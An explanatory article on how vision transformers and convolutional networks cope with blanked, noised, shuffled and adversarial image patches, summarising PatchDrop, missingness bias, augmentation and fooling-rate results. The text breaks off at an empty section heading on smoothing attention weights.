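# Vision transformers and corrupted image patches, and whether training on scrambled patches makes them more robust

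## How a vision transformer reads an image, and how its patches can be corrupted

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. The leading image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over the image, so their early layers combine only nearby pixels. Both kinds of network can identify the main object in a clean photograph with high accuracy, but they combine the parts of the image differently, which may matter when some of those parts are corrupted.

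Outside the laboratory, parts of an image are often corrupted. Mud, dust and road debris build up on the lenses of car cameras and gradually hide parts of the view. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset for testing driving systems, simulates this at three levels of dirt. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test kit for robot vision, adds water droplets and cracked glass. In March 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, stepped up its investigation of Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system over concerns that it failed to detect when glare or airborne matter had degraded its view. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) describes the move as a required step before a recall. That case concerns visibility across the whole frame, whereas a splash of mud ruins some parts of the image and leaves the rest intact. Does a model that works patch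 by patch handle such local damage better than a convolutional network does, and can training help?

### From pixels to a class

The model first cuts the image into non-overlapping patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. P is usually 16, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches (14 per side), and one of 384 by 384 gives 576 (24 per side). Both sizes are common in the literature because Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models at the smaller size and usually fine-tuned them at the larger. In a 224 by 224 image, each patch covers about half a per cent of the picture.

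A colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model flattens them into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix, a step called linear projection. The result is a vector of fixed length, the patch's token. Every patch goes through the same matrix, and no patch affects another at this stage, so damage inside one patch begins as damage to one token. Real dirt can cross patch boundaries. A blot 16 pixels wide that falls across a corner of the grid damages four tokens, so experiments that align the damage with the patches study a simpler case.

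The projection doesn't encode where a patch came from, so the model adds a position embedding to each token. This is a learned vector that belongs to one place in the sequence. When training starts, these vectors hold no information about the layout of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end of training, nearby patches tend to have similar position embeddings, and the embeddings reflect the image's rows and columns. Without position embeddings, the order of the patches would not affect the predicted class.

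The model adds one more vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any patch. Its initial value is learned, and the model uses it to collect the information needed to classify the image. An image of 196 patches therefore becomes a sequence of 197 tokens, which passes through a stack of layers (12 in the "Base" model, the smallest of the original three). Each layer applies self-attention, which exchanges information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. After the last layer, the model keeps only the class token. A classification head, which is a single linear layer in the fine-tuned model, converts this token into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

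### What self-attention does with a damaged patch

Since only self-attention carries information from one token to another, it decides how far the damage spreads. In each layer the model computes three vectors from every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output for token *i* is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

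where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The product of query *i* and key *j* is a score for how relevant token *j* is to token *i*. The expression on the right, known as a softmax, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. Loosely speaking, then, token *i* becomes the sum over all *j* of a_ij times token *j*. Strictly, the sum runs over the value vectors, which are projections of the tokens, and the layer adds the result to the old token instead of overwriting it. Each layer also runs several such operations side by side, called heads, with separate matrices.

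A small example with three tokens shows how the weights can limit or increase the damage from a corrupted patch. The single numbers 4, 6 and 5 stand in for the tokens' value vectors, and dirt on the lens changes the third from 5 to −20. With equal weights, the weighted sum falls from 5 to −3.3. If the scores are instead 2, 2 and −2, with the lowest belonging to the dirty patch, the softmax gives weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The weighted sum is then 4.77, compared with 5.00 for an intact patch with the same weight, so the dirt has little effect. But if the dirty patch's score is 6 instead of −2, its weight rises to 0.96 and the sum falls to −19.1, which is far worse than with equal weights.

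The attention formula doesn't guarantee that a damaged patch gets a low weight. The model computes the patch's key from the damaged pixels, so the corruption changes how heavily the token counts as well as what it contributes. Only experiments can show whether training produces low scores for mud or noise. A low weight in one layer may not be enough, because other tokens can pick up the damage and pass it to the class token later. A low weight can keep out bad content, but it can't recover a feature the corruption destroyed, such as the one that distinguished a wolf from a husky.

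A convolution also computes weighted sums, but its weights stay fixed after training. A 3 by 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by the same nine numbers at every position in every image. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, therefore call convolution content-independent, whereas the weights of self-attention depend on the content. In the example above, a filter with three equal weights returns −3.3 and cannot give the bad value less weight. A filter whose window crosses the edge of a corrupted patch also mixes clean and damaged pixels at the first step.

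This is a reason to expect an advantage for transformers, but it doesn't prove there is one. A convolutional network applies non-linear functions between its filters, and later layers might learn to suppress the responses that noise typically causes. Transformers also do some local processing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers span most of the image, while others attend to small areas, somewhat like early convolutions.

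### Five kinds of patch-level corruption

Patch-level corruption is any change confined to some of an image's patches or applied patch by patch. Researchers have used five kinds, which affect the model in different ways.

The simplest way to corrupt patches is to blank them out. In their PatchDrop test, Naseer and colleagues set the pixels of a chosen share of patches to zero and measure accuracy on what remains. Dropping 100 of 196 patches removes 51% of the picture. A blanked patch stays in the sequence as a token. Multiplying zeros by the projection matrix gives zeros, so the token starts out as only a position embedding, provided no earlier processing step has shifted the pixel values.

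In natural corruption, the experimenter adds noise, blur, fog or a similar effect to selected patches. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) did this with patches chosen at random. The ideal response is less obvious than with a blank patch, because some of the original content usually survives, and a model that ignores a lightly blurred patch loses useful information.

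Replacement swaps a patch for other image content, from a different picture or from elsewhere in the same one. The new patch may be sharp. Its pixels show no damage and may be good evidence for a wrong class, so a model can detect the fault only by comparing the patch with its surroundings.

Rearranging an image's patches destroys its layout without removing any patches. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shuffled patches, rotated them individually, and, as a form of replacement, overwrote the centre of an image with patches from its border. They point out that shuffling the patches amounts to shuffling the position embeddings, so each token keeps its content but gets the wrong position. A person usually cannot recognise the object afterwards, although most of the fine texture remains.

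Finally, adversarial optimisation requires an attacker with access to the model. The attacker fills a patch with random noise and then alters its pixels step by step, each time in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct class. Gu and colleagues ran 10,000 such steps, let the pixels take any value, and aligned the attacked patches with the transformer's grid. Natural corruption, such as a splash of mud, is not optimised against the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes this contrast as average-case versus worst-case performance, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other. The example with three tokens suggests how this can happen, since the mechanism that can push the weight of a bad patch towards zero can also push it towards one if somebody designs the patch to do so.

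### Positive and negative augmentation

Altered images can be used for training as well as testing. A classifier normally learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, and the type of augmentation depends on which predictions give a low loss on those copies.

In positive augmentation, the altered image keeps its label. If a photograph of a dog has a quarter of its patches blanked out but is still labelled "dog", the loss falls only if the model still recognises the dog, so training favours predictions that the alteration does not change. A variant mixes the label in proportion to the content, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% car has a target of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for car.

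In negative augmentation the alteration destroys the object, and the loss penalises the model for recognising the original class anyway. Qin and colleagues write the total as

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{neg}}$$

where the term on the left is the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, L_neg is computed with the scrambled copies, and λ sets the balance between the two. L_neg can, for instance, demand that the model spread its probability evenly over all classes when the input is a scrambled dog. The reasoning behind it concerns non-robust features, cues that predict the label on ordinary test images but fail when the kind of image changes. If a model can still identify a dog after the patches have changed places, it must be using cues that survive the scrambling, such as the texture of fur. Qin and colleagues suspected these cues of being non-robust and designed the penalty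 to discourage them.

Positive and negative augmentation differ in the loss and can use the same altered image. A picture of a dog with its patches shuffled is a positive example if its label is "dog" and a negative example if its label is spread evenly over 1,000 classes. Whoever trains the model therefore has to decide which alterations should leave its prediction unchanged and which should make it uncertain. This can be hard to decide, because an image with half its patches blanked out may still show a dog plainly or may show only grass.

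### Benchmarks and measures

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and measure accuracy as the share of test images for which the model's top answer is correct. Three more test sets measure how accurate the model remains on other kinds of image.

ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 synthetic corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression), and each comes in five severities, numbered 1 to 5. There is also one extra corruption per group, which is why some later papers count 19. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions, since the benchmark should measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model.

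The official score, mean corruption error, is the average of 15 ratios, one for each corruption. Each ratio is the sum of the model's error rates over the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. A score of 100% means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. A model can improve its score just by being more accurate on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version that subtracts the clean error first. Qin and colleagues, among others, instead report plain accuracy on ImageNet-C, where higher is better.

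ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered but difficult photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded candidate images, removed those that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified correctly, and picked from the rest by hand. This makes the set especially hard for ResNet-50, so a transformer's lead over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A may partly reflect how the images were chosen. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroidery. In none of the three sets are the images damaged only in selected patches, so if training on scrambled patches improves results on these benchmarks, the gain is on a different problem from the one used in training.

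Gu and colleagues use the fooling rate to measure how vulnerable a model is to damage to individual patches. They collect P images that both models being compared classify correctly when clean, corrupt them, and count the number Q that a given model then misclassifies. The fooling rate is Q/P, so a model that misclassifies 150 of 1,000 such images has a rate of 15%. Using only images that both models classify correctly when clean prevents a difference in clean accuracy from being mistaken for a difference in robustness.

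## What happens when patches are blanked out

Work on blanked patches began with the PatchDrop test, which Naseer and colleagues published in 2021. It showed a very wide gap in robustness between transformers and the convolutional networks of the time. Later experiments suggest that lost image content explains only part of that gap.

### Three ways to choose the patches

Naseer and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Most of their transformers belong to the DeiT family, which keeps ViT's general design but is trained only on ImageNet, with heavy data augmentation. DeiT-S, the small version, has 22 million parameters, so it is natural to compare it with ResNet-50, which has 23 million. DeiT-B, the base version, has 86 million.

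The random version of the test removes randomly chosen patches, and the reported accuracy is the mean of five runs. The other two versions use DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. In DINO's last attention layer, the class token tends to put most of its attention weight on the main object, so this weight can be used to score how much of the foreground each patch contains. Salient PatchDrop removes the patches that hold the top Q% of the total score, and non-salient PatchDrop removes those that hold the lowest Q%. These two versions need only one run because the scores determine which patches are removed.

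Q measures attention rather than area, so the same percentage can blank very different amounts of an image. Naseer and colleagues note that 50% of the foreground information may lie within 10% of the pixels. In such an image, salient dropping at 50% blanks 10% of the picture, while non-salient dropping at 50% blanks the other 90%.

With half the patches dropped at random, DeiT-S still classified about 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly. DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches dropped, which leaves about 20 of the 196. The transformers also did better in the salient and non-salient versions, which are based on DINO. DeiT-B scored 81.7% on intact images, 75.5% with half the patches dropped at random, and 68.1% and 71.3% in those two versions at the 50% setting.

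ResNet-50's accuracy is oddly low, at the level of chance. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with the same number of validation images in each, so a model that gave every image the same label would score exactly 0.1%. People can usually name the object in a photograph when only half of it is visible, in patches scattered over the frame. If the missing half were ResNet-50's only problem, one would expect its accuracy to be poor but still above chance.

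### How much of the representation survives

Naseer and colleagues also looked at the vector that each model passes to its final classifier. In the transformers this is the class token after the last layer, and in ResNet-50 it is the list of features just before the class scores. They computed the vector *u* for the intact image and *v* for the occluded one, and then the correlation

$$\text{corr}(u,v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i-\bar{u}}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_i-\bar{v}}{\sigma_v}$$

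where the bars denote means, the sigmas are standard deviations, and *n* is the number of entries. The result is 1 if the two vectors rise and fall together from entry to entry, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. Adding a constant to every entry, or multiplying all entries by the same positive number, changes nothing. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), for instance, have a correlation of 1. These are the averages over the validation set under random dropping:

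| Model | 25% dropped | 50% dropped | 75% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| TnT-S | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

TnT-S and T2T-24 are two more transformer variants, and ViT-L is a large ViT with over 300 million parameters. Even T2T-24, the weakest transformer here, keeps about as much of its original vector with three quarters of the patches blanked out as ResNet-50 does with one quarter blanked out.

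The correlations partly repeat the accuracy result, because the classifier works directly on these vectors. If a model's vector barely changes, its prediction usually stays the same. Comparing models also requires a baseline, the correlation between the vectors of two unrelated images. If that baseline were high in DeiT-B and low in ResNet-50, some of the difference between them would not be due to occlusion.

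### A receptive field that adapts to the content

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can influence it. In a convolutional network, the filter sizes and the number of layers fix this region in advance. Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to a receptive field that depends on the image's content, since the attention weights can shift away from blank patches. As evidence, they applied the same mask to every validation image and averaged DeiT-B's attention weights. The early layers attended to all areas, while the deeper layers attended mostly to the unmasked areas.

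This behaviour matches the explanation's prediction, but it doesn't establish the cause. A stronger test would interfere with the attention weights, for example by holding them at their values for the intact image, and check whether the robustness disappears. Naseer and colleagues instead ruled out several simpler explanations.

One concern is that the test suits the transformer's grid. When the black squares coincide with the patches, the blanked tokens differ only in their positions, which might make them easy for the model to discount. Naseer and colleagues shifted the mask so that no black square lined up with a patch. They also repeated the test with other grid sizes, including an 8 by 8 grid whose 28-pixel squares don't match the model's patches, and with single pixels in place of squares. The transformers stayed ahead each time. However, they did best when each black square covered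 a whole number of patches, and ViT-L lost a good deal of accuracy when the mask was shifted, so the aligned results somewhat overstate how well transformers handle missing content.

The class token is not essential either. Swin, a transformer that averages all its tokens at the end instead of using a class token, also beat ResNet-50 in all three versions of the test. The weakness of older convolutional networks was not limited to ResNet-50. Three sizes of RegNetY, a stronger design, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but much worse than DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT.

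### Black squares as evidence for the wrong class

A black square removes content but also adds a dark shape with four sharp edges. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studies how this affects models when debugging tools blank out part of an image to see whether the prediction depends on it. Such tools assume that the model treats a blanked region as absent. The paper uses the term missingness bias for the errors that arise when the model bases its prediction on the blanked regions themselves.

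One of their examples is a photograph of a flatworm. With patches blacked out, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The errors make some sense, since a photograph covered in black squares looks like a crossword. When they randomly removed half of each of 10,000 validation images, ResNet-50's predictions were also concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while those of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

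Two further measurements distinguish this bias from the effect of losing content. ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so the loss of the object cannot be the main reason. They also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close each new prediction was to the original. Once a quarter of the image was gone, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original. When ViT-S's prediction changed, it tended to move to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug.

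This explains the 0.1%, because a network that assigns nearly every image to a handful of classes scores at about the level of chance, however much of the object is still visible. One of Naseer and colleagues' own experiments supports this explanation. They shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black frame of 224 by 224. About 67% of the input is then black, but the whole object stays visible. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% over the four corners and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Naseer and colleagues conclude that transformers can use information wherever it is in the image. The result also shows that ResNet-50 can fail when much of the input is black, even if no part of the scene is missing, though the smaller size of the object may account for some of the drop.

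A test inside ResNet-50 supports this reading. Naseer and colleagues set a quarter of the values entering the first of its four main stages to zero, and accuracy fell to 0.14%. When they did the same at the fourth stage, accuracy was 73.95%, and even zeroing three quarters of the values just before the final averaging step left it at 73.57%. The share of zeroed values was the same in the first two cases, so the drop in accuracy seems to depend on how many layers of filters the zeros then pass through.

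Jain and colleagues got much the same result when they filled the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and blurred patches keep some of their original content. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), replacing pixels with any fixed value does not necessarily remove information, and blanking out pixels in a random pattern may confuse a model more than doing so in an orderly one, because the pattern adds new information.

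The size of the blanked-out squares matters too. Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias in ResNet-50 when the squares were very large, up to 56 by 56 pixels. When Naseer and colleagues used squares of that size, in a 4 by 4 grid, the gap between the architectures narrowed considerably. They suggested that such large squares remove every useful cue, which would hurt both kinds of model. A weaker missingness bias in the convolutional network may also contribute.

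Transformers allow cleaner removal of patches because self-attention works on any number of tokens. A patch's token can be deleted while the others keep their position embeddings, whereas a convolution needs a complete image. Jain and colleagues mostly compared ViT-S with deleted tokens to ResNet-50 with black squares, which gives the transformer an easier task. In a separate check, they blacked out pixels for both models, as in PatchDrop. ViT-S did worse than with deleted tokens but was still much less biased than ResNet-50, so part of its advantage comes from tolerating black squares better.

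The bias affects LIME, a popular tool that scores the regions of an image by switching them on and off. When Jain and colleagues blanked the regions LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, the predictions changed about as often as when they blanked random regions. For ViT-S with deleted tokens, LIME's ranking did clearly better than a random one.

### Architecture or training?

DeiT's training recipe includes random erasing, which overwrites a random rectangle in some of the training images. Training on these images may alone be enough for a model to do well on PatchDrop. Naseer and colleagues did not retrain DeiT with only this step removed, so we don't know how much of DeiT-S's 70% comes from random erasing.

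The closest check in their appendix uses Stylized ImageNet, a version of the training set in which artistic styles replace the natural textures. DeiT trained on it without any augmentation was still more robust to dropped patches than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. Jain and colleagues tested this more directly by training ViT-S and ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet with random crops and horizontal flips as the only augmentation. ViT-S was still far less sensitive to blacked-out pixels. So random erasing isn't necessary for the transformer's advantage, though it may enlarge it. The training wasn't fully matched, however, because other parts of the two recipes differed.

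Training can nevertheless remove much of the convolutional network's weakness. Jain and colleagues retrained both models with half the patches missing from every training image. ResNet-50 then changed its predictions much less readily when patches disappeared, whereas ViT-S behaved almost as before. The size of ResNet-50's improvement suggests that a convolution's fixed weights do not make it impossible to discount a black square. The results better fit a more cautious version of the receptive-field explanation, in which self-attention seems to make tolerance of blank patches easy to learn from ordinary images, while a ResNet needs examples with missing patches. However, the retrained ResNet-50 was tested on the same kind of damage it had been trained on.

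### Modern convolutional networks on the same test

Convolutional networks have changed since ResNet-50 came out in 2015. ConvNeXt, from 2022, keeps the convolutions but borrows other design choices from transformers, including a first layer that cuts the image into non-overlapping patches. Researchers usually compare it with the Swin transformer, which is similar in size and needs similar computation. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) reports clean ImageNet accuracies of 82.1% for the tiny ConvNeXt and 81.2% for the tiny Swin, and 83.1% for the small ConvNeXt and 83.2% for the small Swin.

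Ruiz and colleagues had tested this pair with patch dropping in 2022. According to Lee and colleagues, the new convolutional networks are much less affected by dropped patches than ResNet-50 is, but they still lag behind transformers when more information is lost. Much of the large gap found in 2021 therefore came from comparing DeiT with an old network trained with an old recipe. The standard recipes for ConvNeXt and Swin both include random erasing, so the remaining gap can't be due to only one of them using it.

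Lee and colleagues repeated the random test on grids of 7 by 7, 14 by 14 and 16 by 16, and included models trained with Patch Mixing, an augmentation that inserts patches from other images. This training raised ConvNeXt's accuracy under patch dropping on all three grids, and on the coarsest grid it put ConvNeXt ahead of the standard Swin. Swin gained little or nothing from it. The pattern resembles the one Jain and colleagues found with ResNet-50, but here the patches inserted during training came from other photographs and were not blank. ConvNeXt's improvement on blank patches is therefore harder to attribute to practice on the same damage.

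Lee and colleagues call patch dropping a poor approximation of real obstructions, which are usually objects with a shape and texture of their own. Ruiz and colleagues had studied such obstructions using counterfactual simulation, in which a computer renders the same scene repeatedly and changes one thing at a time, such as the position of an object in front of the target. On the occlusion part of their dataset, the correct class was among the tiny ConvNeXt's top five answers 25.4% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the tiny Swin. For the small versions, the figures were 21.9% and 20.5%. This reverses the order seen at high levels of patch dropping, where Swin did better. All four accuracies are low, so they may reflect how well each model recognises rendered objects in general as much as how it copes with occlusion.

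### The test in current use

More recent work often uses patch dropping to compare transformers. In *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024) adapted one pre-trained ViT-B/16 to 19 tasks, using several methods that train only a small number of added parameters. With 160 patches dropped, or 82% of the image, the best method averaged 19.19% accuracy and the worst 16.13%. On intact images, the same two methods averaged 67.4% and 59.5%. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the damage mainly affects the underlying transformer and has little to do with the tuning method.

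Their averages contrast with the earlier result from Naseer and colleagues, who reported up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image content removed. The models and the amount of training data differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a transformer's tolerance of missing patches depends on the task. Naming the main object in a photograph is relatively easy with patches missing, because many separate parts of a dog, for example, are each enough to identify it.

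Being able to recognize an image from only some of its parts can also be a weakness. In *CODI*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that the class token of a transformer trained without labels concentrates on a few telling patches, such as an animal's eyes or mouth. They trace this to the attention formula, in which the class token's output *z* is the sum of the value vectors v_i, each multiplied by its attention weight π_i. The gradient of the image-level loss with respect to v_i, which determines how training changes this vector, therefore equals π_i g, where *g* is the gradient with respect to *z* and is the same for all tokens. Through this path, a patch with a weight of 0.001 receives a hundredth of the training signal of a patch with a weight of 0.1. The derivation covers only the last attention step and holds the rest of the network fixed, but in a training run they measured a rank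 correlation of 0.925 between a patch's attention weight and the size of its gradient.

The adaptive weights that let a transformer ignore blank patches may therefore also make it depend on a few patches that somebody could blank out. CODI changes the training to counter this dependence. In the baseline method, DINOv2, a student network receives an image with some patches masked and learns to match a teacher network's outputs for those patches. CODI replaces 10% of each target with the teacher's output for the whole image, so that patches with low attention also carry information about what the image shows.

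CODI is only slightly more accurate than DINOv2 at classifying intact images. Dai and colleagues classify each image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features. By this measure, the small CODI model scores 77.1% and the small DINOv2 model 76.9%, while the large models score 81.2% and 80.4%. When they masked from 0% to 90% of the patches at random, CODI was more accurate at every ratio, and its lead grew as more patches were masked. It also kept a clear lead when they masked the patches with the highest attention first, which is harder for a model that relies on a few of them.

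Both models are transformers trained on the same data with the same schedule, so the difference between them comes from the training target, not from the architecture or the trouble convolutional networks have with black squares. But both models were pre-trained with 10% to 50% of the patches masked in half of the large image crops, so only the test ratios above 50% fall outside the range used in training.

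## What happens when patches are hit by noise, blur or weather effects

A patch covered in noise or fog, unlike a blank one, can both help and mislead a model. Gu and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks in similar ways, then measured how well they handled such patches.

### Matched pairs

The study compared four models trained on ImageNet, in pairs of roughly similar size: DeiT-S with ResNet-50, and DeiT-T (5 million parameters) with ResNet-18 (12 million). All four used DeiT's training recipe, with the same data, augmentation and schedule, so a difference between two models is easier to attribute to architecture. On clean images, DeiT-S scored 79.85% and ResNet-50 78.79%. The gap was wider in the smaller pair, with DeiT-T at 72.18% and ResNet-18 at 69.39%.

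Published models differ in pre-training, augmentation, image size and normalisation, and small choices can greatly affect robustness. Gu and colleagues showed this by training ResNet-18 with different normalisation techniques on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. When the network used weight standardisation, which rescales the filters, a single adversarial patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the features, raised this to 71.1%. Accuracy on clean images was about 94% in both cases.

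### Fooling rates from a sixth of the image to all of it

For the corruption test, Gu and colleagues took 10,000 validation images that both models in a pair classify correctly. In each image they picked some of the 196 patches at random and applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to them, one type at a time, at severity 5. Both models received the same damaged images. Corrupting only about four patches hardly affected either architecture. With more patches, the fooling rates, averaged over all images and corruption types, were as follows (in per cent; each ratio divides the ResNet's rate by the DeiT's):

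| Corrupted patches | Share of image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Ratio | ResNet-18 | DeiT-T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16% | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 96 | 49% | 18.2 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 31.6 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| 160 | 82% | 43.4 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 56.4 | 35.8 | 1.6 |
| 196 | 100% | 49.8 | 38.9 | 1.3 | 61.3 | 55.9 | 1.1 |

The transformer has the lower fooling rate in every row, but its advantage depends heavily on how much of the image is still clean. In the larger pair, ResNet-50's rate is about 2.5 times DeiT-S's with half the patches corrupted, but only 1.3 times with all of them corrupted. Corrupting the last 36 patches narrows the gap, adding 16.8 points to DeiT-S's rate and only 6.4 to ResNet-50's. In the smaller pair, the increases are 20.1 and 4.9 points. This is what one would expect if the transformer relies on whatever clean patches remain.

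The edges of the patches could produce a similar pattern. An image with 160 corrupted patches has many borders between clean and damaged squares, while an image corrupted all over has none. If these borders confuse a ResNet, as black squares do, then corrupting the last clean patches adds damage but also removes borders, which would explain why the ResNet's fooling rate rises so little at the end. Gu and colleagues also corrupted larger squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which have less border for the same area, and DeiT stayed ahead. Borders therefore probably don't explain the whole gap, though they may explain some of it.

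ResNet-50 does far better here than in the PatchDrop test, where blanking half the patches reduced its accuracy to chance. Noise and blur leave some of the content in place, and this ResNet-50 was trained with DeiT's recipe, which includes random erasing, so either or both could explain the improvement. DeiT-S also does somewhat better with corrupted patches than with blank ones. It lost about one in eight of its correct answers when half the patches were blanked, but misclassified 7.4% of images when half were corrupted. The two losses should be about equal if DeiT-S made no use of corrupted patches, so it may still get some information from them. The comparison is rough, because Gu and colleagues used only images that ResNet-50 also classifies correctly, and these are probably easier than average.

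DeiT also had the lower fooling rate at each of the milder severities, from 1 to 4. However, the fooling rate can't fully correct for differences in clean accuracy, because the more accurate model may classify even the shared images by a wider margin. This matters most for the smaller pair, where DeiT-T's clean accuracy is almost three points higher.

### What the attention maps show

Gu and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to self-attention, which they believe lets the model ignore corrupted patches. Their evidence comes from attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final class token. DeiT's rollout maps showed less attention on corrupted patches when they covered the main object. Corrupted patches in the background received a little attention, but most of it stayed on the object.

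Attention rollout doesn't work on a ResNet, which has no attention weights. Instead, the paper averages the ResNet's feature maps over all channels and overlays the result on the photograph. The overlay looked almost the same with and without corruption, so the paper concludes that ResNet treats corrupted patches like normal ones.

These are two different measurements, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no fair tool for comparing the architectures on naturally corrupted images. Gradient maps, which they used elsewhere, are too noisy. The comparison relies on example images, and they give no count of how often the pattern occurs. An unchanged ResNet map is also ambiguous, because a network that still responds to the object despite the noise would produce one too.

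Even if the DeiT maps are typical, they don't show why the weights fall. DeiT may detect the noise itself, or it may only give weight to patches that look like parts of an object. A patch of fur under heavy noise no longer looks like fur. Either explanation would help on this test, but in the second case the model would still give weight to a damaged patch that looked like part of an object.

An experiment by Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, gives some support to the second reading. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either half was enough to determine the label, and fine-tuned transformers and convolutional networks on these images. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance with two classes, when they replaced the digit at random, but nearly every model stayed close to 100% when they replaced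 the photograph. ViT-B/16's attention weights were concentrated on the digit. Attention seems to go to whatever made the training task easy, which may not be the most reliable part of an image.

### Adversarial patches reverse the order

The transformer becomes the weaker model when an attacker designs the patch. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, one adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the picture fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. Attention can explain this result as well as the one for natural corruption, since an attacker can design a patch that gets a high attention weight. Adversarial patches did draw DeiT's rollout attention towards themselves. Mixer, which works on the same kind of patches without attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet's, which also fits this explanation. Gu and colleagues also measured the gradient of the class score with respect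 to each pixel, which shows where small changes would affect the prediction most. The adversarial patch held 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-S and 0.42% in ResNet-50, so DeiT is clearly more sensitive to the patch, but by this measure the patch is far from dominating the image.

DeiT is vulnerable partly because the adversarial patch lines up with its grid of input patches. When the adversarial patch could be placed anywhere, so that it covered parts of several input patches, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. DeiT was still more vulnerable than ResNet.

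Naseer and colleagues had found the opposite, with transformers more robust to adversarial patches than a convolutional network. They used universal patches, which have to work on any image, whereas Gu and colleagues made each patch for a single image. A patch made for one image rarely works on another. In Gu and colleagues' transfer test, 16-pixel patches made for DeiT-S fooled it on only 2.1% of other images. Gu and colleagues judged universal patches too weak for their study because those covering only a single input patch fool a model on very few images. Robustness to universal patches is therefore weak evidence of robustness to patches made for a specific image.

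Training may also have contributed, because Naseer and colleagues compared heavily augmented DeiT models with a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) measured how much training can matter for a third kind of hostile patch, one with an optimised texture. ResNet-50 with its usual training recipe classified 19.7% of the attacked images correctly, against 47.7% for DeiT-S. They then added CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels. This raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, so the transformer's whole lead had come from its training.

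### Smoothing the attention weights

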